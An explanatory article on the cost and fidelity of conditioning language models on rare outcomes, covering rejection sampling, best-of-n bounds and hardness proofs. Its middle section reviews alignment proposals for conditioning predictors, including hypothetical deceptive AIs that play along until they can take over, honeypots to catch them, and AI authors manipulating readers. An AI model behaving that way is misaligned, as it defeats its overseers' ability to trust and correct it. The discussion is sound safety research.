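# The cost and fidelity of conditioning generative models on rare outcomes

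## What does it mean to condition a language model on an unlikely outcome?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict each word from the words before it, and it can then produce text by repeatedly picking a next word according to its predictions. Conditioning the model on an outcome means keeping only the texts in which that outcome holds, such as stories that end happily or mathematical papers whose proofs are correct. Running the model until it produces a qualifying text takes three tries on average if one text in three qualifies, but a million if one in a million does. Faster methods tend to produce texts that differ from what the model would have written in those rare cases.

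Engineers face this problem when they want a model to write database queries in a strict format or verse that fits a meter. It also matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Some alignment researchers have hoped to obtain difficult research by asking a model what people would write in an unlikely world where the research had already succeeded. Whether that could work depends partly on elementary probability, which a toy model with four texts can illustrate.

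### From next words to whole texts

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the opening "So long and thanks for" to illustrate how a language model generates text. The model in the example gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word, "the" 0.33, and a few other words the rest. The program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, calculates new probabilities for the following word, and repeats until it draws a special marker that ends the text. Real models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference doesn't matter here.

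Multiplying the steps together gives the probability of a complete text:

P(text) = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × P(third token, given the first two) × …

So a program that only ever predicts the next token also defines a probability for every text it could possibly write. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, take this as their definition: a language model is a probability distribution over strings. (There is a technical catch. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) gives examples in which the probabilities of all finite texts add up to less than one, because some of the probability leaks away to texts that never end.)

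A predictive model is any model trained to assign probabilities to data and to continue it accordingly. The simplest example is a base model, a language model that has only been through pretraining, the first stage of training on text. Its probabilities estimate how likely a text is to appear in writing of the kind it trained on. Commercial systems are then trained further. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants in a later stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good outputs. After that stage, a model still defines a distribution over texts, but its probabilities no longer have such a simple meaning.

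### Conditioning by hand

A toy model can write only four texts, each a two-word report on an attempt to prove a theorem. It starts with "Induction" 80% of the time and with "Symmetry" 20% of the time. The next word is "works" 1 time in 32 after "Induction" and half the time after "Symmetry". Multiplying the probabilities of the two words gives the middle column of the table. For example, "Induction works" has probability 0.8 × 1/32 = 0.025.

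| Text | Probability | Probability given that the text ends in "works" |
|---|---|---|
| Induction fails | 0.775 | 0 |
| Induction works | 0.025 | 0.2 |
| Symmetry fails | 0.100 | 0 |
| Symmetry works | 0.100 | 0.8 |

Conditioning on the text ending in "works" rules out the two texts that end in "fails". The two that remain have a total probability of 0.025 + 0.100 = 0.125, so the condition holds one time in eight. Dividing each of their probabilities by 0.125 makes them sum to one and gives 0.2 and 0.8, the values in the last column. In general, if the condition has probability p, the probability of every text that meets it changes from P(text) to P(text)/p, and the probability of every other text becomes zero.

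"Symmetry works" is still four times as likely as "Induction works" after the condition is applied. True conditioning preserves these ratios, unlike other ways of forcing a model to comply. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) explains why this matters. Suppose a model assigns 100 times as much probability to the sentence that potatoes were first cultivated in South America as to the sentence that they were first cultivated in Africa. If both sentences meet some condition, conditioning keeps the odds at 100 to 1, and so preserves what the model has learned about potatoes. A method that meets the condition without keeping the ratios may not preserve that knowledge.

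Conditioning on the last word also changes the odds for the first word. Without the condition, the toy model starts with "Induction" four times out of five. Among the texts that end in "works", four out of five start with "Symmetry".

### Free sampling, prompts and finished texts

People use the word "conditioning" for requests that differ considerably in difficulty. In free sampling, the model generates text with no condition. A prompt fixes the start of the text, and the model writes the rest. One can also require the finished text to have some property, such as ending in "works" or containing a correct proof.

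A token-by-token model can condition on a prompt without any extra calculation, because it already predicts each token from the ones before it. If the toy model is given the opening "Symmetry", the conditional probabilities of "works" and "fails" are one half each, the same as if the model had generated "Symmetry" itself. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) therefore calls exact sampling from a fixed opening "immediate". This is true however rare the opening is. A user can type fifty words that the model would almost certainly never produce by sampling freely, and the model will continue them as fast as it continues "Once upon a time".

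Conditioning is this easy only when the fixed text comes first. *Reviving Any-Subset Autoregressive Models with Principled Parallel Sampling and Speculative Decoding* (2025) points out that an ordinary left-to-right model does not support fixed text anywhere else, as when filling a gap in a story whose ending is already written. A prompt that asks for a property also does not guarantee it. Prompting with "Here is a correct proof" only conditions on the text beginning with those words, so what follows may not be a correct proof.

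A condition on the finished text is harder because every earlier word has to reflect it. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, write out the rule, which is Bayes' theorem applied to one token:

P(next token, given the text so far and the condition) is proportional to P(next token, given the text so far) × P(condition holds in the end, given the text so far and that token)

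In the toy model, "Induction" gets 0.8 × 1/32 = 0.025 and "Symmetry" gets 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.1. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become the 0.2 and 0.8 in the table. The model supplies the first factor at every step, but it does not supply the second, which is the probability of meeting the condition across all possible continuations. Kim and colleagues illustrate why the second factor matters with the condition that the word "malaria" never appears. Openings such as "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of" have to become rarer, in addition to blocking the word itself, because "malaria" is likely to follow them.

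Looking ahead is quick when there are only two words and four possible texts. But vocabularies now often exceed 100,000 tokens, as Lipkin and colleagues note, which allows more than 10^100 possible continuations of twenty tokens. The sum can be this large even when the condition is simple. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) uses the example of a text that ends in the word "love", where the exact probability is a sum over all the sequences with that ending.

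Pachet and Roy prove that no general shortcut can avoid the sum unless it also solves a notoriously hard counting problem. They take a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and build a model that generates m random zeros and ones, one for each variable. The text ends there if those values make the formula true, and continues for one more token if they don't. The probability that a text has exactly m + 1 tokens, counting the end marker, is then the fraction of all possible assignments that make the formula true. Anyone who could compute that probability exactly could therefore count the formula's solutions. Computer scientists call such problems #P-hard and know of no fast general method for solving them.

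This is a worst-case result, and many conditions are easier. Pachet and Roy point out that if a simple model's next word depends only on a bounded summary of the past, many conditions on the text's form, such as a fixed length, can be calculated exactly and efficiently. Large language models lack such a summary because their next token can depend on everything before it. A condition like "this proof is correct" is also difficult because a proof that is correct so far can still fail at a later step.

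### How unlikely, and how far away

These probabilities can be so small that it helps to measure them in bits. A condition has log₂(1/p) bits of improbability, where p is the probability the model gives it before conditioning. One chance in eight is 3 bits, the same as three heads in a row from a fair coin. One in a thousand is about 10 bits, and one in a million is about 20. Each additional bit halves the probability. A rare condition is one to which the model gives very low probability, and we use 20 bits as the standard example.

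Bits are also a natural unit for language models because prediction is closely tied to compression. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes training a predictor as equivalent to training a compressor. An ideal compressor uses log₂(1/p) bits to store a text of probability p, so likely texts take fewer bits than unlikely ones.

One more measure compares whole distributions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of a distribution Q from a distribution P is

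KL(Q‖P) = the sum over all texts of Q(text) × log₂[Q(text)/P(text)]

The KL divergence of Q from P is the average, over texts drawn from Q, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each text is under Q than under P. It is zero when the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It also depends on the order of the distributions. For the toy model and its conditional version, swapping P and Q makes the divergence infinite, because the toy model gives positive probability to texts that the condition rules out.

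Now let Q be the conditional distribution and P the original. In the table, "Induction works" went from 0.025 to 0.2, eight times likelier, and "Symmetry works" went from 0.1 to 0.8, also eight times. The logarithm of eight is 3 in both cases, so the average is 3 bits, exactly the improbability of the condition. This always happens. Conditioning multiplies every surviving text by the same factor, 1/p, and the average of a constant is that constant:

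KL(conditional‖original) = log₂(1/p)

Kim and colleagues give this derivation and then show a stronger result, that among all distributions that always meet the condition, the true conditional diverges least from the original model. A method that writes "Symmetry works" every time also meets the condition, but its divergence from the original is log₂(1/0.1), about 3.32 bits. The extra 0.32 bits is exactly its divergence from the true conditional. Any method that fully satisfies a 20-bit condition therefore diverges from the model's ordinary output by at least 20 bits.

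How much work it takes to travel that distance is a separate matter. A long prompt can cover hundreds of bits for nothing.

### Reports and facts

Since prompting takes little compute, an obvious plan is to write the hard condition into the prompt. One could begin a text by stating that its proofs are correct, instead of searching for texts with correct proofs. *Conditioning Generative Models*, an early post on the idea, tries this with a fictional researcher called Alice. In the prompt, Alice has claimed solutions to 47 open problems in mathematics and AI alignment, and three machine proof checkers and seven well-regarded researchers have confirmed them all. The model then continues the text with an interview in which Alice answers questions.

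The prompt supplies a report that people and machines checked the proofs, which doesn't guarantee that the proofs are correct. The post itself raises the worry that Alice could have manipulated the checkers and the researchers. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) calls this an observation conditional, meaning a condition on what someone would see or record rather than on what is true in the world. The paper compares a language model's training data to the view from a camera. The model learned from what was written down and collected, so a user can specify only written records. The truth of a record is one possible explanation for it, and its influence depends on how likely the model rates it relative to error, fraud or fiction.

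As a partial solution, *Conditioning Generative Models* suggests asking Alice for some of the proofs and checking them independently. If the proofs are in a form that a trusted program can verify, the program can check their correctness from the finished text alone, which removes the observation problem for those proofs. But this brings back the harder kind of conditioning, where most outputs may fail the check. Also, no trusted program can verify much of what one might want from Alice, such as sound advice on a research plan.

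### Cost and fidelity

The cost of a conditioning method is whatever it needs to produce outputs that satisfy the condition: samples, computation, further training, or the evidence a prompt must contain before the model's predictions reflect the outcome. The simplest method, rejection sampling, draws texts freely and discards those that fail the condition. It needs 1/p draws on average to produce one that satisfies it, which is eight for the toy condition and about a million for a 20-bit one.

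Fidelity is how closely the outputs match the true conditional distribution. A method can satisfy a condition every time and still have low fidelity. Suppose the toy model chooses its first word as usual, and we then force the second word to be "works". Every text now meets the condition with no extra computation, but 80% of them are "Induction works", compared with 20% under the true conditional distribution. The KL divergence from the true conditional is 1.2 bits.

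Methods often reduce computation by sacrificing fidelity, or the reverse. Kim and colleagues show how the two combine when someone trains or prompts a substitute model to meet the condition more often, then discards its remaining failures. The divergence of the true conditional from the substitute is exactly the infidelity of the surviving texts plus log₂ of one over the substitute's success rate. If a substitute for the toy model wrote all four texts equally often, half its outputs would pass, so each success would take two draws on average, compared with eight for the original. The survivors would be an even mix of the two passing texts instead of a one-to-four mix, which loses about 0.28 bits of fidelity.

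All these figures assume that the toy model's own probabilities are correct. When the goal is to get research out of a model, its output should be judged against what an accurate predictor would write, and the model may fall short of that standard where its training data is sparsest. If symmetry arguments succeed one time in a hundred but the model gives them a 50% chance, even a perfect sample from the table's last column misrepresents which approach a successful proof would use.

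## How was conditioning supposed to give safe and capable work?

In 2022 several alignment researchers began to describe large language models as predictors that people could use by choosing what to condition them on. They took the idea largely from a writer who publishes as janus. Arun Jose credits janus with the strategy in *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (July 2022).

Much of the earlier writing on AI risk was about agents, systems that choose their actions to achieve a goal. janus argued that a model trained only to predict text doesn't fit that description. It can continue a courtroom drama with the prosecutor's speech or the defense's, and nothing in its training favors either side. janus called the network a simulator and the characters it writes simulacra, and compared the network to the laws of physics, which govern how everything moves but aren't directed at any outcome.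 A model that predicts text very well can still write as a fool, a saint or a crook, depending on the opening the user gives it. A user might therefore be able to pick a character who does useful work.

### Alice and the textbook from the year 4000

Adam Jermyn tried to work out the details in *Conditioning Generative Models*, the post with the fictional researcher Alice. He was responding to Evan Hubinger, who had asked whether well-chosen conditions could reveal if a helpful-looking character was secretly deceptive, assuming the model stayed accurate whatever it was conditioned on.

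In Jermyn's simplest prompt, Alice introduces herself as the world's best alignment researcher and then answers an interviewer's questions. Even if her answers score well on a set of test problems, Alice could be the researcher she claims to be, an AI with other goals that is playing along until it can take over, or an overconfident human who happened to do well on the test.

Jermyn adds 132 theorems and Alice's proofs of them to the prompt to make it less likely that she is merely overconfident, since anyone who can prove that many theorems probably has real mathematical ability. But the user has to supply the proofs, so this can't raise Alice's ability far above that of the best human mathematicians. The version with 47 solved open problems avoids this limit by including a report that others checked her solutions.

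For the deceptive Alice, Jermyn proposes a honeypot, a tempting opportunity that only a misaligned AI would take. In one version, a country's leaders have promised control of their weapons and factories to any superhuman AI that helps them destroy another country. The user then has the model write what people in that world observe, and a takeover would reveal that Alice is misaligned. Jermyn concedes that this wouldn't catch an AI that misbehaves subtly, such as one that spends a million years nudging human culture toward making paperclips.

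His other plan describes a civilization with plenty of time instead of Alice. In this prompt, humanity agrees in the year 2000 to ban research on making machine learning more capable, treats chips with more than 10,000 transistors as controlled substances, and spends 2% of its GDP on the alignment problem. This lasts until the year 4000, when researchers announce a solution and publish a textbook with proofs. Machines and independent readers check it over the following century. The prompt ends where the textbook begins, so the model has to write the textbook. Jermyn suggests sampling several textbooks from slightly different histories, comparing them, and running the proofs through one's own proof checkers.

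Jermyn acknowledges that the proposal loses most of its appeal if the model isn't accurate under arbitrary conditions or can't handle such long spans of time. One commenter doubted that a real model would simulate 2,000 years, pointing out that AlphaFold, an AI system, predicts protein structures without simulating how proteins fold. In a July 2022 follow-up, Jermyn assumed a model that is reliable only about futures that continue from its training data, and asked it for only the next five years of posts on an alignment research forum. He would condition on the United States banning exports of chip designs to gain a few more years before anyone builds dangerous AI.

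The longest treatment came in January 2023 from Hubinger and colleagues, including Jermyn. Their basic proposal is to predict the most useful things that humans could write, and they tried a small version on GPT-3.5. Given only the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution exists. When they added "ARC Technical Report" before the heading, naming a research group that works on alignment, it wrote the introduction to a report on a purported full solution. As they acknowledge, this shows only that the prompt produced text about a purported solution. GPT-3.5 had also been trained further after pretraining, which makes the example harder to interpret.

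### Why a predictor seemed safer than an agent

Jose's argument starts from the fact that a conditioned model weights outcomes by how likely they are, regardless of how well they achieve a goal. A powerful agent asked for many paperclips might turn everything it can reach into paperclips. A predictor that continues a text about someone who wants a lot of paperclips will describe a trip to the store, because that is how people usually get them. This is true of true conditioning in general, since it keeps the relative odds of all outcomes that meet the condition. But the protection depends on the request. If the condition requires more paperclips than all the world's stores hold, a shopping trip can't meet it, and the likeliest remaining story could be a strange one.

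Another reason is that a model in pretraining never acts on its own output, as janus pointed out. It assigns probabilities to the next token of an existing text, and its score depends only on how well it predicts that text. Making later text easier to predict or influencing readers would therefore not improve its score.

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that prediction is a safer training goal because it is simple. Training can produce a model that has some other goal and predicts well only because doing so helps it get through training. They think this is more likely when the intended goal is complicated, such as satisfying human preferences, because training may then find a simple wrong goal more easily than the right one. Predicting the next token is a very simple goal for a model that already understands the world, so wrong goals lose most of their advantage in simplicity. But the model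 must also represent how events in the world end up as training text, which they say adds some complexity back.

Even a harmless predictor could produce dangerous output by accurately predicting a dangerous author. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want the model to predict human authors. They expect, with little argument, that text written only by humans will be "fairly safe", even when the humans are unusual, and they explicitly don't extend this to text by AI systems. Later they warn that a malicious user could ask for weapon designs from a world in which war had stopped AI development. "Safe" here mainly means that the text doesn't come from an AI trying to manipulate its readers.

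### How much to ask for

Predicting only humans limits what the model can do. Hubinger and colleagues set the limit at what some conceivable group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, perhaps five years. Conditioning the model on the existence of work beyond that limit practically guarantees that it will predict an AI author. They therefore accept that the method won't work for arbitrarily capable models. They hope that the first models powerful enough to transform the world will fall below the limit, and that people can use those models to work out how to align the next ones.

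Work well below the ceiling could still be valuable. Users could condition a model that imitates a single researcher on that person having slept well and being in a good mood, and so get a long run of the researcher's best work. Predicted researchers also have an easier job than real ones because they only have to work out what should be done, and people in the real world can do it. This is why Hubinger and colleagues even consider conditioning on a nuclear war that some alignment researchers survive. The war would set back AI development and give the survivors a long time to work, and the model's users could read their results without living through the war.

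The paper also advises against asking for more ability than the model has. If a model can't solve the alignment problem, a prompt that insists on a solution won't change that, but it will make the condition less likely, which increases the risk that the model attributes the work to an AI. The paper suggests listing conditions in order of decreasing probability, measuring the quality of the output under each one, and stopping when it no longer improves. This requires a way to measure quality, which exists for machine-checkable proofs but is much harder to find for research advice.

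### Five premises

The whole argument needs five things to be true:

1. The model is a predictor. This fails if pretraining produces a system with goals of its own, or if later training turns a predictor into one. Hubinger and colleagues accept that none of their safety methods would apply to a model that had stopped being a predictor.

2. People can impose the condition at a bearable cost. A prompt costs almost nothing, but it can only report evidence of success. The premise fails if no prompt of practical length carries enough evidence, and users have to search for outputs that pass a test instead. For a 20-bit condition, that means about a million draws.

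3. The model's predictions stay accurate under the condition. Training improves predictions about text that exists, and nobody has text from the year 4000. The premise fails if accuracy doesn't extend that far, or if the model continues the prompt as fiction or as a present-day guess about the future.

4. The likeliest explanation of the condition is benign. This fails if luck, error, fraud or an AI author accounts for the reported success better than human skill does. Even a perfectly accurate predictor can fail here, since it would accurately predict what a fraud would write.

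5. The output is good enough to matter. This fails if the model lacks the ability, if the likeliest text that meets the condition is mediocre, or if users can't tell good work from bad. janus raised a related problem. A published article isn't laid out in the order in which someone would work out the answer, so a model that writes one from top to bottom may have to state a conclusion before it has done the reasoning.

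The premises are hard to satisfy together. Better work usually calls for a less likely condition, which tends to require more compute, take the model further from its training data, and make unusual explanations more likely. The proposal works only if some conditions are demanding enough to satisfy the fifth premise and likely enough to satisfy the second, third and fourth.

### Wentworth's objection

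John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that there may be little room between these limits. He considered imitating human researchers the best of the simple alignment ideas, since the imitations should do no worse than the researchers and could run faster. But asking a model for a post Wentworth will write in 2050 makes it predict what he will publish in our world, rather than simulate him working in a stable, protected environment. If the model can't go beyond ideas he already has, the post is useless. If it can, and it correctly predicts that AI will take over before 2050, the accurate continuation is whatever that AI would publish under his name. A useful model has to generalize far enough to produce new ideas but not so far that it produces the AI's post, and nobody knows how wide that range is.

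He also expressed the limit in bits. If the model assigns a 1 in 32 chance to humanity surviving advanced AI, conditioning on survival takes 5 bits. If the chance is one in a million, it takes about 20, and strange events such as a nuclear war, an asteroid or an intervention by aliens may account for most of that probability. Few of these events would let researchers keep working undisturbed. Suppose the model assigns one chance in ten million to researchers quietly solving the problem, and nine in ten million to disasters that stop AI. Conditioning on "no takeover" keeps that ratio, so nine samples in ten come from the disasters. The user would have to specify the desired world in much more detail. Wentworth thought that prompts couldn't do this, because a prompt only selects among texts from our world, and that someone would have to change the model's internals instead.

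He concluded that imitation helps mainly when humanity is already close to solving the problem. He still recommended it in an emergency, advising anyone with a very capable model and no time left to ask for research from the near future and read it before asking for more.

Some of the comments on his post question whether bits are the right measure. One reader observed that a day-by-day list of rain and sunshine is extremely improbable but still ordinary, and a model can continue it without trouble. The reader suggested that one could condition on a run of unremarkable weather that changes voter turnout in key districts and so elects politicians who regulate AI strictly, but acknowledged that such a convenient pattern might suggest that someone had engineered the weather. Similarly, in a coin example from the same discussion, ten coins on a table would all show heads 1 time in 1,024 if someone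 had tossed them, but someone may have placed them that way.

The weather example shows that bits alone don't measure the danger, but it doesn't answer most of the objection. The danger depends on how probable the benign explanation is compared with the others. Surviving against million-to-one odds makes an asteroid more likely, while twenty days of ordinary weather don't.

Another reader replied that novels already describe worlds other than ours, so a better prompt might be enough, such as a prompt for a post by someone who has spent 30 years in a stable research environment. Wentworth answered that people in our world wrote all those novels. A model could learn how posts change over time from posts written in different years. But if AI is on course to take over our world, the training data contains nothing from a world where it isn't.

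Other readers tried to avoid conditioning on the distant future. One proposed running thousands of copies of today's researchers in parallel, which stays close to the training data but gives up long chains of work in which each result builds on the last. Running many copies also adds risk. If each run independently has probability p of containing a deceptive AI, Hubinger and colleagues calculate that the first such AI can be expected after about 1/p runs. Another reader suggested having the model repeatedly predict the same researcher at roughly the same date, each time with written notes from the earlier rounds. That allows longer chains, but Hubinger and colleagues later argued against feeding results back in as conditions. A year's worth of research is less likely to appear overnight than over a year, so the improbability compounds with each round.

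One comment pointed out that a model's predictions can change the future it is predicting, a problem Wentworth had deliberately left out. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model whose forecast of a stock market fall causes its users to sell, which makes the forecast come true. If several predictions would each come true once people read them, accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the model gives.

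### Where the proposal stands

Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025) revisits the 2023 argument. He considers the argument's claim about pretraining largely confirmed, because training purely on prediction has continued to produce predictors instead of agents as models have grown. In early 2024 he put the chance that pretraining alone would lead to catastrophic misalignment at 5 to 10%, and he has since lowered it to 1 to 5%.

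He worries more about reinforcement learning, which could select harmful personas. He still thinks, as he argued earlier, that this gets worse as models become more capable, because they get better at writing as a real superintelligent AI might and no longer have to rely on AIs from fiction. He is most concerned about training models on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, because he thinks that enough of this would produce an agent with long-term goals. In 2024, he estimated a 20 to 25% chance that such training would lead to catastrophe.

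Hubinger's assessment supports the first premise for base models, but most people use models that have had further training. In 2023 he and his coauthors guessed that this training mostly draws out abilities that pretraining already produced. Kaplan's 2026 account, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code during reinforcement learning, fits that guess poorly. In late 2025 Hubinger thought that reinforcement learning was still largely bringing out personas already present in the base model, but that this would change as models received more of it.

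He still wants AI systems to do alignment research, and calls using them for its hardest parts "a very good plan". His list of research priorities includes interpretability, human oversight with AI assistance, and limiting the damage a misaligned model could do, but not conditioning a predictor on unlikely worlds. The simulator idea survives in the theory that later training makes a base model favor one kind of character, such as Anthropic's assistant Claude. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* says this theory explains why a model fine-tuned on archaic bird names starts answering in Victorian prose, but is pessimistic about relying on it to make superintelligent AI safe.

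## How much does it cost to draw an output that meets a rare condition?

Rejection sampling takes 1/p draws on average, where p is the probability of the condition. Let N be the average number of draws. The user always makes one draw, and with probability 1 − p it fails and they need N more on average. So N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p. The outputs that pass follow the true conditional distribution exactly, because discarding the failures doesn't change the relative probabilities of the rest.

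A condition of b bits therefore takes 2^b draws. The table is based on texts of 1,000 tokens and an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens.

| Improbability | Average draws | Tokens | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 1 million | $10 |
| 20 bits | 1.05 million | 1.05 billion | $10,500 |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 1.1 quadrillion | $11 billion |

If the price per draw falls tenfold, the same budget can reach conditions that are only 3.3 bits, or ten times, rarer. When each draw has probability p of meeting the condition, the first success takes 1/p draws on average, but the actual number varies widely. After 1/p draws there is still a 37% chance that none has passed, and a user who wants to be 99% sure of a success has to budget for 4.6 times as many.

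These prices don't include checking the texts, which adds little if a program can do it. If a person needs ten minutes per text, finding one that meets a 20-bit condition takes about 87 working years of reading. The checker also has to be extremely reliable, because at 20 bits, one that wrongly passes one bad text in a thousand would let through about a thousand bad texts for each good one.

Even fairly ordinary conditions can take hundreds of draws to meet. Kim and colleagues drew 30-token texts from Gemma-2B, a small language model, and found that about 1 in 435 contained the word "amazing", a condition of 8.8 bits. They also gave gloomy story openings to a version of GPT-2 trained on short stories, and about 1 in 200 of its stories ended on a very positive sentence. They used 800,000 draws to train a substitute for Gemma that used "amazing" 42% of the time, so each success took 2.4 draws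 on average. Rejection sampling would have produced about 1,800 texts containing the word from the same 800,000 draws, with no loss of fidelity, so the training saves draws only for someone who wants more texts than that.

### Keeping the best of n

Best-of-n sampling draws n texts, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. It fixes the number of draws in advance and doesn't need a pass mark. If the score is pass or fail, it amounts to rejection sampling that stops after at most n draws, and it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that a single draw passes. For a 20-bit condition (p = 2^−20) and n = 2^20, that is about 63%.

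How far this moves the output away from the model's usual behavior has a simple limit, with logarithms to base e:

KL(best-of-n‖original) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula comes from ranking all possible texts by score. Each text gets a position u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's probability on lower-ranked texts. An ordinary draw is equally likely to land at any position, while the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-n draws, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

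*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound, and gives an example where it is far too high. If a model has two equally likely outputs and one is better, best-of-n can at most make the better one certain. That is a divergence of 1 bit, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when individual outputs are so improbable that the n draws rarely include the same one twice.

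For n = 1,000, the bound on the divergence is 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits. For n = 2^20 it is 18.6 bits, less than the 20 bits needed by any method that always meets a 20-bit condition. With a pass-or-fail score, the actual divergence at this n is only about 11.7 bits, because more than a third of the time every draw fails and the user gets an ordinary failure.

So the distance grows with the logarithm of n, while the number of draws grows with n. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-n output can beat a single ordinary draw up to n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 99.9% for n = 1,000, but beating an ordinary draw is much easier than being one in a million. The bound is much larger when the two distributions are swapped: *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives n − 1 − log n for the divergence of the original from best-of-n, or about 992 at n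 = 1,000. This is because best-of-n almost never returns the low-ranked texts that the original model often produces.

### What a prompt supplies

A prompt can cover 20 bits cheaply because it supplies evidence in place of draws. Imagine a model that works out what kind of author it is continuing by Bayes' theorem, and suppose that one author in a million is of some rare type, such as mathematicians who could settle a famous open problem. The odds after reading a prompt are

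odds of the rare type = prior odds × P(prompt | rare type) / P(prompt | everyone else)

The prior odds that the author is of the rare type are one to a million, or about −20 in base-2 logarithms. Each token adds the logarithm of how much likelier a rare author is to write it than an ordinary one. If tokens add 0.1 bit on average, meaning a rare author is about 7% likelier to write each one, then 200 tokens add 20 bits and bring the odds to about even. Another 100 tokens bring them to about a thousand to one in favor of the rare type. At the price used above, reading 200 tokens costs a fifth of a cent.

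Someone still has to find those 200 tokens, and the model is unlikely to generate them unprompted. The probability it assigns to the author being of the rare type averages one in a million over all the texts it might generate, so the chance that a freely drawn text ever raises that probability to one half is at most two in a million. Finding such a text by sampling therefore takes at least half a million draws on average. A user who already has a page by such an author can use it as the prompt and avoid the search.

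The user needs text that other authors would be less likely to write than the rare type would. "I am a brilliant mathematician" provides few bits of evidence because almost anyone can type it, and typing it ten times adds little. Imitators also limit what a prompt can achieve. If one author in a million is the rare type, and ten in a million write exactly like that type without having the ability, no amount of text in that style can raise the probability that the author has the ability above 1 in 11.

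Even a prompt that makes a model meet the condition more often may not give the true conditional distribution. When Kim and colleagues prompted Gemma to use the word "amazing", far more texts contained it, but the texts were more alike than those from rejection sampling and tended to use the word near the start.

### Looking ahead

In principle, a model could write a text that meets a rare condition in one pass, with no failed drafts, by using the token-by-token rule from earlier. Written out in full, with c as the condition, the rule is

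P(next | so far, c) = P(next | so far) × P(c | so far, next) / P(c | so far)

The fraction on the right is the chance of success after adding the token divided by the chance before. In the toy model from earlier, a report ends in "works" one time in eight. Starting with "Symmetry" raises the chance to one half, a gain of 2 bits, and "works" then makes it certain, a gain of 1 more bit. Starting with "Induction" lowers the chance to 1 in 32, a loss of 2 bits, and "works" then makes it certain, a gain of 5 bits. Both texts gain 3 bits overall. In the same way, every text that meets a 20-bit condition gains exactly 20 bits, spread over its tokens.

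The difficulty is knowing the chance that a continuation will meet the condition. The program could estimate this by drawing continuations and counting how many pass, but at the start of a text with a 20-bit condition, it takes about a million continuations to see a single pass. Each estimate takes as much computation as rejection sampling, and the program needs one for every candidate token. A rougher estimate takes less computation, but its errors make the sampler approximate.

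The problem gets harder when another neural network classifies whether an output meets the condition, as with tone or toxicity. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* explains that this classification doesn't break down into simple rules about individual tokens.

Language models asked for a line of exactly twelve syllables often miss by one. Pachet and Roy think this happens because looking ahead is difficult, and the choice of early words has to allow for how the line can end. They also prove that finding just the single most probable text is NP-hard, so settling for that text doesn't help in general. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large class of puzzles whose solutions are easy to check but which nobody knows a fast general method for solving.

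### Easy to check, hard to find

Jermyn gives the example of a text that must begin with the factors of a large number. Anyone can check such a text by multiplying, and anyone who knows the factors can put them in a prompt. If the factors are unknown and the number is the product of two 1,024-bit primes, finding them by guessing random primes of the right length amounts to meeting a condition of more than 1,000 bits.

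The order of the text greatly affects how hard it is to generate. The blog post *theoretical limitations of autoregressive models* compares two requests. In the first, a model chooses two random primes, prints them and then prints their product, which only requires multiplication. In the second, it has to print the product first. If a fast program could do this one token at a time with the right probabilities, anyone could start it with a product they wanted to factor and read the primes from its output. So if factoring is hard, no such program exists. The post also shows that if factoring is hard for typical numbers, the output distribution of any fast token-by-token program has almost no overlap with the correct one once the numbers are long.

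Bits of improbability measure how much computation is needed by someone who can only draw outputs and check them. A method that exploits the structure of a problem can need far less. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit number. Guessing a factor would have been a problem of more than 400 bits. According to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026), Claude coordinated the computing capacity, and the work needed no new algorithm.

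Ivezic considers the larger, 2,048-bit numbers used in encryption still out of reach for ordinary computers. In late November 2026 a rumor spread that an AI company had found a fast way to factor them. EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026) reports that Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist whose blog post had started much of the speculation, rejected the claim that a lab had a practical polynomial-time method (one whose work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length). Some of the excitement seems to have come from papers by Google Research. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) quotes an engineer who points out that the papers prove how long the best existing method takes but don't offer a faster one.

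But nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and it could be easy even if P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions have no polynomial-time method. Kim and colleagues get a more general result by assuming only that P ≠ NP. They describe a model that writes a puzzle and then guesses its solution, and they condition on the guess being right. This rules out puzzles without solutions. A model that followed the conditional distribution token by token would have to avoid such puzzles while still writing the puzzle, so it would need to determine which puzzles have solutions. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time model can do this for every puzzle.

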